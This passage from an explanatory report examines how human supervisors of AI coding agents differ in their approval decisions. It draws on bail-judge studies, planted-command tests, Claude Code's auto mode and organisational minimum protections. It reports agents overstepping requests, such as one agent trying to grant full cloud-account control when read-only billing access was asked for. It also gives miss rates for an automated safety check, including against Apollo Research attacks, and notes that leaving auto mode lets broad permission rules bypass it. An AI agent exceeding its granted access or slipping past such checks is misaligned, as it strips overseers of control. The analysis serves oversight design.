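Language models are a poor substitute for particular people, though. *PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested whether nine models could predict what data real people would share from descriptions of their experience with AI, their stated attitudes to privacy and, where available, their demographics. The best model matched the real answers only 40.4% of the time, mostly on scales with four or five options. Stated attitudes were often not the best predictor, so an organisation probably won't learn much from asking supervisors how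 cautious they are, either.

Comparing pairs of actions that differ in one respect can help show what supervisors disagree about. In one of Pochampally's pairs, the agent is about to move a meeting. In one version the user has asked it to, and in the other the user has only asked it to look for conflicts in the calendar. Across 12 such pairs, the share of "act" answers fell from 81% to 53% when the user hadn't asked for the action. The share fell by only 8 percentage points for one student, who treated a missing request as almost irrelevant, and by 58 for another, who treated it as a strong reason to stop. Supervisors could discuss that difference more usefully than a kappa of 0.54.

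Leniency can also vary with the subject of the request. In Wu and colleagues' study of data permissions, participants chose "always share" for 56% of requests about entertainment but only 22% of those about finance. In both entertainment and smart-home data, about 85% of participants either allowed everything or refused everything, but only 32–44% did so in shopping, finance and travel. A single leniency score might therefore describe someone's attitude to sharing entertainment data quite well but be nearly useless for financial data.

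### Twenty-one standards in one court

Nobody has yet published a comparison of this kind for supervisors who have each made thousands of real decisions about the same agent. Courts have records on that scale, and a magistrate deciding whether to release someone is loosely similar to a supervisor deciding whether to approve an action. But the stakes are much higher in court, and the magistrate hears arguments from both sides.

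Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied 22,361 bail decisions from 2020 to 2025 in Harris County, Texas. Their analysis covers 21 magistrates. After certain arrests, such as those for domestic violence or repeated drunk driving, a magistrate decides whether to release the person on a personal bond, which requires no upfront payment. Anyone refused one must provide money or stay in jail. The magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of these cases.

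For each magistrate, the researchers searched for small decision trees that reproduced the decisions. A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions, here about recorded facts such as the defendant's age and previous warrants. In about 18% of the cases, the decision differed from what every good tree for that magistrate predicted. The researchers read the records of 100 of these cases and found forms with errors, charges in other counties, and details missing from the data, such as how violent an assault had been. They then removed all such cases. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a tree at most five questions deep matched at least 85% of the remaining decisions.

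This makes the magistrates look more predictable than they were, because the researchers had already removed the cases the trees got wrong. For a magistrate with a typical share of removed cases, 85% of the remainder is about 70% of all decisions. But the trees didn't just predict refusal every time. Judge 4's tree was right 93% of the time when grants and refusals counted equally.

The trees differed greatly between magistrates. Age mattered for all 21 and the number of previous warrants for 19. For 12, whether the defendant was African American was among the 15 most informative facts. The trees for Judge 16 were wrong about 6% of the time on that magistrate's own cases, but much more often on the cases of Judges 1 and 8. For defendants aged 24 or younger, the trees for Judges 4 and 9 gave opposite answers 94% of the time. This disagreement is between two models, since no defendant had the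 same hearing before both magistrates.

To compare actual decisions, Manchanda and colleagues matched each case with two similar ones, one decided by the same magistrate and one by a different magistrate. Similar cases got the same result 76% of the time when the same magistrate decided both, and about 55% of the time when different magistrates did.

Manchanda and colleagues call 55% close to random guessing, which would be right if the magistrates had granted half of the bonds. At the overall refusal rate, two magistrates who ignored the facts would agree about 71% of the time (0.825² + 0.175²). The matched cases may have had a more even mix of outcomes, but without a chance-corrected figure, 55% is hard to interpret on its own. The gap between 76% and 55% is better evidence because both figures use the same starting cases. Some of that gap could come from differences in caseload. A program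 guessing the magistrate from the facts of a case was right 13% of the time, against 5% for a random guess, so the cases matched between magistrates may have been less similar.

If each magistrate had trained an adaptive system to learn their tolerance, every system could predict its own magistrate well, and together the systems would reproduce 21 different standards. Each system would probably apply its standard more rigidly than the magistrate did, because a decision tree always gives the same answer to the same recorded facts. It would miss the violent assault that the data described as an ordinary one. Which magistrate a defendant happened to get would matter as much as before, and perhaps more.

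The study shows that a system can be accurate about each magistrate even when the magistrates share no common standard. It doesn't show which magistrates had the better standard, because it has no data on who later missed court or committed another offence.

### Auto-approval and interruption among Claude Code users

The largest body of data on people who supervise agents is in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), though it compares groups of users rather than individuals. It covers Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to around 9%. A turn is the work the agent does from when it starts until it stops.

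Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users have switched from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. To include this in the safety margin, let *w* be the share of auto-approved harmful actions that the supervisor interrupts in time. Then, with *a* and *d* as before,

m = (1 − *a*) × *d* + *a* × *w*

A supervisor who is asked to approve every action but refuses only 13.6% of harmful ones, the rate at which testers in Anthropic's later study refused a dangerous command, has a safety margin of 0.136. A supervisor who auto-approves everything but interrupts one harmful action in five has a margin of 0.2, so more auto-approval can go with more protection. The one in five is an invented value for *w*, which Anthropic didn't measure. For an action that takes a fraction of a second, such as deleting a file, *w* must be close to zero.

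The rise in interruptions also doesn't measure prevented harms. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks that need more help.

By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written allow-rules, and Anthropic found that users were approving 97% of the permission prompts they still received. But they rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. A low refusal rate for individual commands therefore doesn't mean that people accept whatever the agent proposes. They may find a plan easier to judge than a shell command, and most of the commands were probably harmless.

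Later figures won't be directly comparable, because Anthropic's automated check (auto mode) became the default on most plans on 14 August 2026, unless the user or an administrator had set another one. Users previously had to choose to stop approving each action, but now they may have auto-approval because they never opened the settings. Auto mode also ignores users' broadest rules, so those rules no longer describe what runs. Anyone who compares supervisors by their settings should record whether the supervisor, an administrator or the manufacturer chose each one.

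If supervisors rely more on interruption, an organisation needs to know whether they would interrupt at the same points. Modgil's three annotators looked at the same run of a coding agent and marked 8, 6 and 15 of its 56 actions. No action was marked by all three. Kappa was 0.35 for one pair, 0.09 for another and −0.18 for the third, which had no marked actions in common. This was a single run, and the measure is harsh because it counts two people as disagreeing even if they would have stepped in only one action apart. Even so, it seems unwise to assume that two people watching an agent provide the same protection.

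### When inconsistency matters

Consistency between supervisors means that similar cases get similar treatment, whoever is in charge. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues point out that this isn't always desirable, because differences in people's judgements can reflect useful differences in knowledge, experience or values. In other settings people reasonably expect uniformity, and researchers who study fairness in organisations treat consistent decisions as part of a fair procedure.

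Inconsistency matters most to people who are affected by an agent but have no say in who supervises it. Suppose an agent asks to send two customers' purchase histories to an outside delivery company. Monday's supervisor refuses the request for the first customer, and Tuesday's supervisor approves the request for the second. Nobody could give the second customer a good reason for the difference. Even if the supervisors' decisions are sensible on average, being too strict with one customer's data doesn't make up for being too lenient with another's.

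Many differences are harmless, though, such as different rules about what an agent may do with each person's own music or money. Two developers can also safely disagree about whether an agent should ask before it reformats a draft, if both will read the draft before publication. When several people review the same action, some disagreement is useful because one of them may notice a problem the others missed.

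Supervisors who decide consistently can still be wrong. Two of Anthropic's paid testers picked at random would have given the same answer to the dangerous command about 76% of the time, nearly always because both approved it. A team that approves everything would agree perfectly, so a comparison of supervisors needs to include some actions for which the organisation already knows the right answer.

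## Deciding which differences may change the system's autonomy

Suppose an organisation finds that one engineer refuses three times as many doubtful actions as another. An adaptive agent would treat this as a reason to ask the two engineers about different things. Whether it should depends on why they differ and who would bear the consequences if the more lenient engineer is wrong.

### Reasons to allow personal latitude

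Latitude here means letting a supervisor's choices or track record change what the agent may do. The simplest argument for latitude is that people are entitled to take risks that fall only on themselves, such as letting an agent spend their own money.

People also differ a lot in what they want to hand over. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 tasks in nine areas of life. Each person rated one randomly chosen task from each area by how much of it an AI should do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (everything). Travel (2.40) and communication (2.37) had the highest averages. People wanted to keep more of their professional work (1.96), medical matters (1.95) and creative work (1.93), and most of all mental health and emotional support (1.51).

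The averages don't show how strongly people disagree about how much to delegate to AI, and any single default would annoy many of them. In personal finance, people handed over the entire task in 17.0% of answers and none of it in 18.7%. Even in mental health, where people wanted no AI involvement in 31.8% of answers, they wanted the AI to do everything in 10.0%.

Many respondents wanted the AI to do part of a task but leave some decisions to them. One wanted an agent to find suitable appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues call this bounded autonomy and see it as a recurring preference. Yet respondents explicitly kept a right to review, choose or veto in only 8.8% of the 2,156 written answers the researchers classified, while they asked the AI to carry out the task in 48.0%. Some people may have taken a veto for granted, since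 they were asked only how the AI should do the task. The tasks were also hypothetical, and most respondents already knew AI well and liked it.

Another argument is that needless requests use up attention, as in Turan's simulation of a tiring reviewer. Consistent with this, the paid testers in Anthropic's coding study refused about 17% of dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other requests.

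This argument mainly supports asking everyone fewer needless questions. It supports varying the system's autonomy by supervisor only where a question is needless for one supervisor and useful for another. For example, an engineer who runs a database command every day may gain nothing from being asked to approve it, while a newcomer might learn from the request that the command locks a table.

Finally, some supervisors are better than others, and a rule that binds them all equally wastes the judgement of the best. This is the strongest argument for letting the system's autonomy vary by supervisor when people other than the supervisor bear the risk, but it needs evidence of who the better supervisors are.

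### Reasons against it

Customers and colleagues didn't choose the supervisor, and a supervisor's preferences may give them little weight. Wheeler and colleagues asked respondents how much each task affected the well-being of people they cared about. After adjusting for trust in the AI and other factors, the researchers detected no relation between the answers and how much of the task respondents wanted to automate. Supervisors would presumably give strangers even less weight. Even a profile that captured such preferences perfectly would therefore do little to protect anyone but the supervisor.

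A lenient supervisor can also look skilled, because most of what an agent proposes is harmless. If an agent proposes 1,000 actions and 10 are harmful, a supervisor who approves everything makes the right decision 990 times. A careful supervisor who refuses 6 of the harmful actions, but also 20 harmless ones, is right only 976 times. The careless supervisor scores higher, finishes sooner and gets fewer complaints from colleagues, despite approving ten harmful actions rather than four. If the damage appears months later, the organisation may never connect it to either supervisor.

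Responsibility also becomes hard to assign. A supervisor who approves a particular deletion can be asked why. But if a learned profile allows the deletion, the supervisor never saw it, the employer never set the threshold, and the manufacturer never knew what was in the database. Weber and Taneja propose that a person must sign for each increase in autonomy, which would at least identify who made the decision. However, the person who signs for "file edits" may not have foreseen the edit that causes trouble.

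### Judges who overrule an algorithm

Another comparison from the courts concerns whether some people use discretion better than others. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 bail cases from 2016 to 2020 in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. Judges saw the recommendation and could override it for any reason, which they did in 18% of cases. By law, they could consider only the risk of misconduct, defined as missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended.

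A simple comparison of misconduct rates would confuse skill with strictness, since a judge who releases only the safest defendants will see little misconduct. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge *j* with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate:

Δⱼ = Mⱼ − Aⱼ

Mⱼ is the misconduct rate among the defendants the judge released. Aⱼ is the rate that would have resulted if the algorithm had released the same proportion of defendants, starting with the lowest risk scores. A judge who is more lenient than the algorithm but ranks defendants in the same order has a Δ of zero. A positive Δ means the judge's overrides made the decisions worse.

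The algorithm would have released some people whom the judge jailed, and nobody can observe what they would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to its 62 judges more or less at random within each shift, so the judges faced similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, and their cases show roughly how that whole group behaves when released. The researchers extended the trend across judges to estimate what would happen if every defendant in the group went free.

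Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it (standard error 6 percentage points). About 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random, though this estimate is much less certain (standard error 14 points). Overall, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. The study found that the other 10% of judges were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm, meaning that the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk was smaller.

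The differences reflected more than luck. Among the 54 judges with enough cases, performance in the first half of their cases correlated at 0.64 with performance in the second half, after correcting for statistical noise. This is good support for giving latitude to people with proven skill.

Years of experience, a law degree and a past as a prosecutor didn't predict a judge's skill, and neither did how often the judge overrode the algorithm. Former police officers were less likely to be in the more skilled group. The skilled judges ranged from lenient to strict in how often they released people. An organisation that gave more latitude to its longest-serving people, or to those who overrode the algorithm most often, would have had no reason to expect better decisions.

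The skilled judges seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the skilled ones reported giving more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances. The less skilled judges reacted more to irrelevant events. After a hearing involving another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they cut releases by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the skilled judges didn't cut them. An adaptive system that learned from those shifts would have treated a temporary reaction as a change in the judges' tolerance for risk.

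The 90% figure shouldn't be applied to people who supervise AI agents. It comes from 62 judges and one algorithm, and *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews other comparisons of judges and algorithms and finds mixed results. In one of these, the algorithm made more errors than the judges. In the first randomised field trial of algorithmic advice to judges, those who received it had error rates similar to those of judges who didn't. Angelova and colleagues could estimate how many judges were skilled, but their estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify reliably which ones.

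### Confidence and experience with agents

A supervisor's confidence, like seniority, may be a poor guide to how well they supervise. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks didn't reveal. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such errors. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was hardly any higher when they succeeded.

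People who often delegated work to AI agents were no better than others at catching the errors. Programming ability did seem to matter, with beginners catching 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, so it is sensible to consider knowledge of the subject when choosing supervisors. But there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and even the advanced group missed 43% of the errors, so testing supervisors is better than relying on their CVs.

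### Planted tests

A planted test is a harmless imitation of a dangerous action, placed among real approval requests. The organisation knows the request should be refused, so it can count how often a supervisor refuses. Airports have long used a similar test, in which software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*). According to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*), many countries require such tests, and airports also use them to identify weak screeners.

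Anthropic's August 2026 study is the largest to test people supervising an agent by planting dangerous commands in its requests. Each of the 1,053 paid testers saw one planted command. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Approving the command didn't run it, because only the text of the request had been changed. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

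The check let through 116 commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those. Requiring both the check and the tester to approve would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. However, an engineer who knows which server holds live customer data has information that the check may lack, and the skilled judges had this kind of advantage. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the check would have blocked in these sessions, which matters because a check that blocked every command would have a 100% catch rate.

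The study tested each person only once, so its results can't be used to rank the testers. The results would look the same if every tester had a 13.6% chance of refusing any dangerous command, or if 143 testers always refused and the other 910 never did. A second test would have helped to distinguish these cases, because only about 19 testers would refuse both commands in the first case, compared with 143 in the second.

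Planted tests should include harmless requests that look alarming, because catch rate alone rewards people who refuse everything. Hofer and Schwaninger found that some airport screeners raised no alarms on ordinary bags while others raised them on up to 19%. A standard measure that separates skill from strictness is

d′ = z(share of harmful requests refused) − z(share of harmless requests refused)

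where z is the inverse of the function Φ in Ou's model, so it turns a probability back into a score. A supervisor who refuses 80% of harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones has a d′ of 0.84 − (−0.25) = 1.09. One who refuses 60% and 20% has a d′ of 0.25 − (−0.84) = 1.09. They are equally good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The stricter supervisor does stop more harm, but anyone could do that by refusing more of everything, at a cost in blocked work.

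The tests given to different supervisors also have to be equally hard. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed the hidden error in one task only 8% of the time and in another 75%. A supervisor who happened to get the hard tasks would look incompetent.

### How many tests it takes

Suppose three supervisors, Dara, Eli and Finn, each get 20 planted tests of equal difficulty and catch 12, 8 and 2. A suitable 95% interval for small samples is the Wilson interval. For a catch rate *p* in *n* tests, with *c* = 1.96, it is

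[*p* + *c*²/2*n* ± *c*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *c*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *c*²/*n*)

For Dara this gives (0.6 + 0.096 ± 1.96 × 0.120) / 1.192, or 0.584 ± 0.197.

| Supervisor | Caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dara | 12 of 20 | 60% | 39–78% |
| Eli | 8 of 20 | 40% | 22–61% |
| Finn | 2 of 20 | 10% | 3–30% |

Dara's interval lies entirely above Finn's, so we can tell those two apart. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two people are equally good, so the other pairs need a direct comparison. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that two equally good supervisors would get results at least this different.

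| Pair | Probability of such a gap by luck | Can 20 tests separate them? |
|---|---|---|
| Dara and Finn | 0.2% | Yes |
| Eli and Finn | 6.5% | Not quite, by the usual 5% standard |
| Dara and Eli | 34% | No |

Luck is a bigger problem in larger teams. If 30 supervisors all have a true catch rate of 40% and each takes 20 tests, the best score would typically be about 12 and the worst about 4, so giving the top scorer more latitude would reward luck. An organisation needs about 100 tests per person to distinguish a catch rate of 60% from one of 40%. With that many tests, the intervals (50–69% and 31–50%) just stop overlapping.

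Airport data suggest similar or larger numbers. In 2025, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners over four years. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. On average, a screener needed 125 tests for a reliability of 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when the result has consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining. Under the formula behind these figures, 20 tests would give a reliability of only about 0.27.

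Those screeners were hard to tell apart partly because most of them did well. As the average catch rate rose towards 90%, the number of tests needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189. If supervisors of AI agents differ more than the screeners did, fewer tests will be needed. Screeners who caught more planted images also caught more real prohibited items that people tried to smuggle through. But screeners caught a smaller share of the real items than of the planted images, so planted tests can make everyone look better than they are.

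Suppose a supervisor answers 50 requests a day, one of them planted. Twenty tests take four working weeks, and 214 take about ten months, by which time the supervisor's attention may have changed. For most teams, a pass mark is more realistic than a ranking. If the organisation wants to be reasonably sure that a supervisor catches more than half of harmful actions, it can require 15 catches out of 20, which gives an interval of 53–89%. Showing that someone beats an automated check with a catch rate of 89% is much harder. Even 20 out of 20 gives an interval of 84–100%, and lifting the lower end above 89% would take 32 catches in a row.

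### Which differences should count

Sending a skilled supervisor fewer approval requests can waste their skill, because the safety margin depends on the share of harmful actions they see as well as the share of those they catch. A supervisor who sees half of the harmful actions and catches 90% of those has a margin of 0.45, lower than the 0.54 of one who sees 90% and catches 60% of those. Proven skill is therefore a better reason to let someone decide difficult requests or overrule a block than to ask them less often. Reducing requests is safe only if nearly all the actions that then run without approval are harmless. That depends on the supervisor's rules and has to be tested separately.

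It also matters whether someone can undo the action. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that agents' mistakes can be damaging or irreversible, and that people can't reliably catch them by reviewing the finished output. An action should count as reversible only if someone is likely to notice the mistake in time and can repair it, for example from a backup. On the scale Anthropic uses to grade harm, overwriting a scratch file scores 0 out of 10, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

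The table combines these considerations. "Skill shown" means the supervisor has passed enough planted tests on the kind of action in question, including harmless look-alikes.

| Who bears the harm | Can it be undone? | Skill not shown | Skill shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the supervisor | Yes, such as re-sorting their own photos | The supervisor's settings and learned profile decide | The same |
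| Only the supervisor | No, such as buying a non-refundable ticket | The agent asks unless the supervisor has expressly told it not to; a learned estimate isn't enough | The same |
| Other people too | Yes, such as changing a shared test server that has a backup | The organisation's common rule decides | The agent may ask less about this kind of action, as long as the supervisor keeps passing tests |
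| Other people too | No, such as sending customer records to another company | The agent asks, and someone with proven skill answers | The agent still asks, and this supervisor may answer |

Skill makes no difference in the top two rows because people may take foolish risks with their own property. Confidence, seniority and a long record of approvals aren't in the table. A supervisor can always ask the system to make more requests than the table requires, but refusing too much shared work will hold up colleagues and customers.

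The hardest part will be deciding whether harm falls only on the supervisor. Moving a supervisor's own meeting wastes the time of everyone invited, and letting an agent read the supervisor's messages exposes what other people wrote. When in doubt, it's safer to assume that others are affected. At work, nearly everything will fall in the lower two rows, since even the files on an engineer's own laptop usually belong to the employer.

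## Setting minimum protections that no supervisor can lower

When an agent can harm people other than its supervisor, the organisation has to set a minimum level of protection for them, the institutional floor. Supervisors can still set different standards above that minimum, but customers and colleagues should be tolerably safe even under the least careful supervisor.

### Four kinds of floor

An organisation can forbid some actions outright. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, does this with an agent that runs its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that lists the employee records the agent may use and the most money it may transfer. Secure hardware then checks every action and blocks any that the credential doesn't allow, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media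 Development Authority.

An organisation can also require approval for certain actions every time, whatever a profile has learned. IMDA suggests this for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible, or unusual for the agent, such as opening a database unrelated to its work. It gives the example of CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding agent. If a developer has allowed a command that fetches documentation, and the agent later proposes a similar command that also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can ask for approval again.

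Another option is to cap auto-approval by limiting *a*, the share of harmful actions that run without an approval request. This is hard to enforce because nobody knows which actions in a log are harmful. To estimate *a*, the organisation could run a fixed set of known harmful actions through each supervisor's profile in a test environment. If the profile auto-approves more than, say, 20% of them, the organisation tightens it until it passes.

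Finally, an organisation can add a check that applies no matter who is supervising. This could be a program or a second person, as long as it can stop an action that the supervisor or the profile has already allowed.

These floors have very different effects on the three hypothetical supervisors introduced at the start, whose agent proposes ten harmful actions a week. A is asked about nine of them and refuses 60% of those. B refuses the same share but is asked about only four. C is also asked about four but refuses only 10%. For the two rows about particular actions, suppose three of the ten harmful actions send data outside the company and are otherwise typical.

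| Floor | A: harmful actions that get through | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| Sending data outside is forbidden | 3.2 | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| Sending data outside always needs approval | 4.4 | 6.5 | 9.4 |
| *a* capped at 0.2 | 4.6 | 5.2 | 9.2 |
| A separate check stops 89% | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

The cap works well for B, who catches most of the extra harmful actions. The cap and mandatory approval both do almost nothing for C, because they only give C more requests to approve with little scrutiny. Forbidding an action cuts everyone's total by the same 30%, but it only works for actions that somebody thought of in advance and that nobody has a good reason to take.

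The separate check does best here because 89% is a high catch rate. It is the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's automated check blocked in the study with paid testers. If *H* is the number of harmful actions, *m* the safety margin without the check and *c* the check's own catch rate, the number that get through is

*H* × (1 − *m*) × (1 − *c*)

Because the last factor is the same for everyone, the gap between A and C shrinks from 5 harmful actions a week to about 0.5, but C still lets through 2.1 times as many as A.

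Multiplying like this assumes that the check is no more likely to miss the actions that a supervisor misses than any others. Anthropic's study suggests that this is wrong. The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5.2% of those it let through, so some commands seem to have been hard for both. In the extreme case, where a supervisor misses everything that the check misses, A, B and C would all let through 1.1 harmful actions a week, despite A's extra care.

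That figure is also the most useful thing about the check. No more than 1.1 of the ten can get through, however careless the supervisor is, as long as the 89% holds for the actions the agent actually proposes.

### The one-way rule

Under a one-way rule, a supervisor profile can make the agent ask as often as the supervisor likes, but can make it ask less only within a band that the organisation sets. In a system like Ou's gateway, which allows an action when the predicted probability of approval is above a threshold, the rule would be

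θ = max(θ_min, θ_profile)

where θ is the threshold in force, θ_min is the organisation's minimum and θ_profile is the supervisor's choice. Suppose the default is 0.90 and the minimum is 0.85. A supervisor who chooses 0.99 gets 0.99, and one who chooses 0.60 gets 0.85.

The asymmetry makes sense because the two mistakes harm different people. If the agent asks too often, the supervisor loses time and will soon complain, but if it asks too little, the person harmed may be a customer who has never heard of the agent.

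But a minimum threshold doesn't restrain a system that learns from approvals. In the earlier example, the predicted probability of approval for a write to the source folder was 0.94 after ten approvals. Ten more would raise it to 0.96, so the agent could write there without asking even under a strict minimum of 0.95. The band therefore has to limit what the agent does without approval, for example by listing actions that always require it, however often they have been approved before.

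It also isn't always obvious whether a change strengthens protections. A developer who forbids an agent to run shell commands restricts it, but may also prevent it from backing up a database before editing it.

In Claude Code, whether developers can override an organisation's rule depends on where an administrator puts it. An organisation can add a rule such as "never delete customer records" to a list called "soft_deny", but developers can add exceptions of their own. The automated check combines the two, so according to Anthropic, a developer's exception can override the organisation's rule. A different list, "permissions.deny", blocks an action before the check runs, and nobody can override it if an administrator has put it in the centrally managed settings.

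### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode, which replaces most approval requests with Anthropic's automated check, is probably the most widely used minimum protection of this kind. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files and edit files inside the project without the check, since developers can review and reverse those edits. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the check, a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations because a persuasive one might lead to a bad decision. A fast first pass flags anything doubtful, and a slower second pass reconsiders the flagged actions.

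Most of the check's instructions are the same for every user. Organisations and users can fill in three parts: which systems to trust, what to block and what exceptions to make. The default block list covers more than twenty kinds of action, including mass deletion of cloud storage, turning off logging and running production deployments.

Auto mode has "hard denies" for actions that its check should never approve, even if the user asks, such as sending code or passwords outside the company. Organisations can add their own. Auto mode also sets aside personal rules that would allow any shell command or any Python program, but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter. Administrators can fix the default mode for the whole company and disable the mode that skips permission checks altogether. Anthropic reports that Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, made auto mode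 the default for all 550 employees.

A user can still get around this floor by leaving auto mode or by running a hard-denied command by hand. Leaving auto mode also brings the broad personal rules back into force. If an engineer once wrote a rule allowing any Python program and now switches to manual approval to be careful, those programs would run with neither the automated check nor an approval request. Manual approval would then be looser than auto mode for the commands that can do the most damage, even though it sounds stricter. An organisation that relies on auto mode should find and remove such rules.

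The floor can also differ between teams. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that some teams at Garner Health learned to make the check more or less permissive for their own work. That may be reasonable, but then someone has to know which version each team uses.

The check also depends on the supervisor in a subtler way, because its result depends partly on whether the user asked for the action. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. For instance, a request to "clean up" a set of code changes doesn't give the agent permission to overwrite the project's shared history. A supervisor who writes vague or sweeping instructions will probably get less protection from the check than one who writes precise instructions.

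### How well the automated check works

The 89% catch rate came from commands chosen to be clearly dangerous. Anthropic has published results for other material, including synthetic attacks designed by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company.

| Material | Share of dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 1,053 planted commands | 11% |
| 52 real actions in which the agent did more than Anthropic's staff wanted | 17% |
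| 1,000 generated attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
| Apollo's attacks, before and after Anthropic strengthened the check | 12%, then 7% |

The 52 real actions are the closest to what a supervisor would face, but they come from an earlier version of the check. The 17% figure represents only nine of the 52 actions, so its 95% interval runs from 9% to 30%. If the true figure is 17%, the three supervisors would let through about 0.8, 1.3 and 1.6 harmful actions a week instead of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.1.

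The check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff. At that rate, it would stop about four of the 990 harmless actions that the agent in the example proposes each week. A blocked agent usually tries a different approach, so most of these mistakes cause little disruption.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A language model graded how severe the harm in each session was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database, which the user hadn't explicitly requested, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual approval also did worse at every other level of severity.

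This is better evidence than an experiment with paid testers in one respect, because people were working on their own projects. But the figures are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what gets flagged. If 100 of 10,000 manual sessions are flagged and 6 of those contain serious harm, the share is 6%. If 300 of 10,000 auto-mode sessions are flagged and 7 of those contain serious harm, the share is 2.3%, even though one more session contained serious harm. Anthropic gives no totals that would rule this out. Users also chose auto mode for themselves at that time, so they may have been doing different work. On the other hand, auto mode lets the agent do more before it stops. If its sessions contained more actions, the comparison would understate its advantage.

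Some cases are easy to judge without statistics. An Anthropic employee asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing records, and the agent tried to assign a role with full control of the company's cloud account. The check blocked the assignment because it didn't match the request. A supervisor might have caught it too, but would have needed to know what that role allowed.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Vorwerck describes how an engineer at the payroll company Gusto uses auto mode for most work but approves each step by hand when the agent can change production infrastructure. For work like that, the check is a minimum, and the supervisor adds to it.

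### Organisation settings and user settings

OpenAI makes a similar distinction for its coding agent, Codex. *Managed configuration* defines "requirements" as limits that users can't override, such as when the agent must ask for approval and how far it is isolated from the rest of the computer. "Managed defaults" are starting values that users can change during a session, but Codex restores them the next time it starts. OpenAI uses requirements for its own staff to keep a common baseline while it tests different configurations for different teams.

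Developers' published rules for their models rank instructions in a similar order. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks a developer's instructions above a user's. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, a business can adjust Claude's behaviour within Anthropic's limits, and users can adjust it further within what the business allows. Claude should also be more suspicious of requests to loosen its behaviour than of requests to be more careful, which is effectively a one-way rule.

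However, a model can misread or ignore a written rule, whereas it can't use a tool that has been disconnected. IMDA therefore recommends that organisations build limits on higher-risk actions into the system itself. If an agent mustn't change a database, giving it read-only access is safer than telling it not to write. IMDA adds that safeguards written into prompts tend to vary between users, which is the problem minimum protections are meant to solve.

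### Written rules and the agent's own judgement

An agent that knows when to ask could, in principle, provide a minimum protection. Pochampally tested this idea by giving ten models the 156 scenarios that the three students had judged. Each model saw every scenario five times and chose from the same four responses as the students.

The models' answers depended on the wording of the question. When Pochampally worded 48 of the scenarios in five equivalent ways, the share in which a model chose to act shifted by anywhere from 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 to 52.5 for GPT-OSS-20B. If supervisors write their own instructions, an agent without fixed rules could give them different protection even when their instructions mean the same thing.

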